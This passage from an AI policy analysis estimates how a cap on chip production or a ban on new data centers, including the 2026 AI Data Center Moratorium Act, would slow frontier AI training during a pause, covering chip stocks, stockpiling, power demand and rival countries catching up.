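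The last column may understate a cap's effect, because researchers need chips to test new methods. If software progress depended almost entirely on the compute available for experiments, as one earlier estimate suggests, it would nearly stop under a full halt. That estimate is probably too strong, since researchers could use existing chips more carefully or take some from other work. But a cap would probably slow software progress at least a little.

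The argument for a cap, despite the existing stock of chips, is that it would delay the jump. After two years of uncapped growth, a developer could train a model with 28 times the compute of the last one by using 5% of the world's chips. If production had fully halted for those two years, the same run would need 28% of the world's chips, more than any one company is likely to control. Several companies, or a government, would have to combine their chips, which would be slow and hard to hide.

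A halt in chip production that continued after training resumed would also slow later progress. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would go from using 1% of the fixed stock of chips to using 5% after a year and 10% about five months later. After that, they could make their runs much larger only by taking most of the world's chips or training for longer. Whitfill and colleagues attribute about half of the recent progress in time horizons to compute, so progress might then continue at about half its old speed, through software improvements alone.

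A very long halt would shrink the stock, because if chips last six years, nearly all those in use at the start of 2027 will be gone by the end of 2032. In a pause of one to three years, only dismantling working chips would reduce the stock much below 50 million H100e.

A cap would also give countries longer to respond to cheating. In Gan's example of two rival countries, the one that is behind can catch up faster the longer a pause lasts, because its compute keeps growing. Under a full halt in production, its compute would grow only as chips already made were installed. Software or moving existing chips into a secret project could still shorten the time it needs to catch up.

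Whether this extra time justifies a cap depends mostly on how much more compute a dangerous system would need. If the last model before the pause was already close to dangerous, a cap would do little, and governments would have to control how people used existing chips. If a dangerous system would need 20 or 50 times as much compute, a cap could keep any single company from getting that much for years, though better software might make up the difference. Nobody knows which is true, which is a reason to combine a cap with monitoring of chip use, since neither would be enough in both cases.

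### Banning new data centers instead

American politicians have proposed a halt to building data centers, which would limit how many chips companies could run but not how many they could buy. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill from U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers on their neighbors. It covers sites used for AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI.

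Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said the AI Data Center Moratorium Act would slow AI development to give democracy time to catch up (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a companion bill in June, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

The bill doesn't limit making or buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If that share held and world output stayed flat for two years, American buyers would receive about 58 million H100e but have no new place to install them. That is more than the world's entire stock at the start of the pause. Such a ban could therefore keep computing power in use low while a very large stockpile built up in warehouses.

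Companies would have trouble sending the chips abroad, because the bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, and few countries would have such laws at first. But American law couldn't stop a foreign company from building data centers with chips that had no connection to the United States.

Buyers would probably not pay for all 58 million chips. At $15,000 each, they would cost about $870 billion, and they would lose value in storage as better chips came out. Even without a ban, when Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave a cautious sales forecast in September 2026, he told analysts that the company could ship significantly more chips but wasn't sure customers would install them on time, CRN reported. A construction ban would make that worry much more serious, and orders would fall.

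How far chip orders fell would depend on how long buyers expected the ban to last. If they thought Congress would lift it within a year, they might keep buying to be ready, especially if they feared that competitors would do the same. If they expected it to last five years, they would cancel most of their orders, and the ban would work much like a production cap. A short ban is therefore most likely to leave many chips uninstalled.

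Those chips couldn't all start working on the day the ban ended. At 0.9 to 1.1 kilowatts each, 58 million H100e would need 52 to 64 gigawatts of electricity for the computers alone, and a new data center usually takes one to two years to build. Owners could use some of the chips sooner by replacing old ones in existing buildings. If efficiency at the largest sites kept improving at its recent rate, the same electricity could run about twice as much computing power on the newest chips as on those from two years before.
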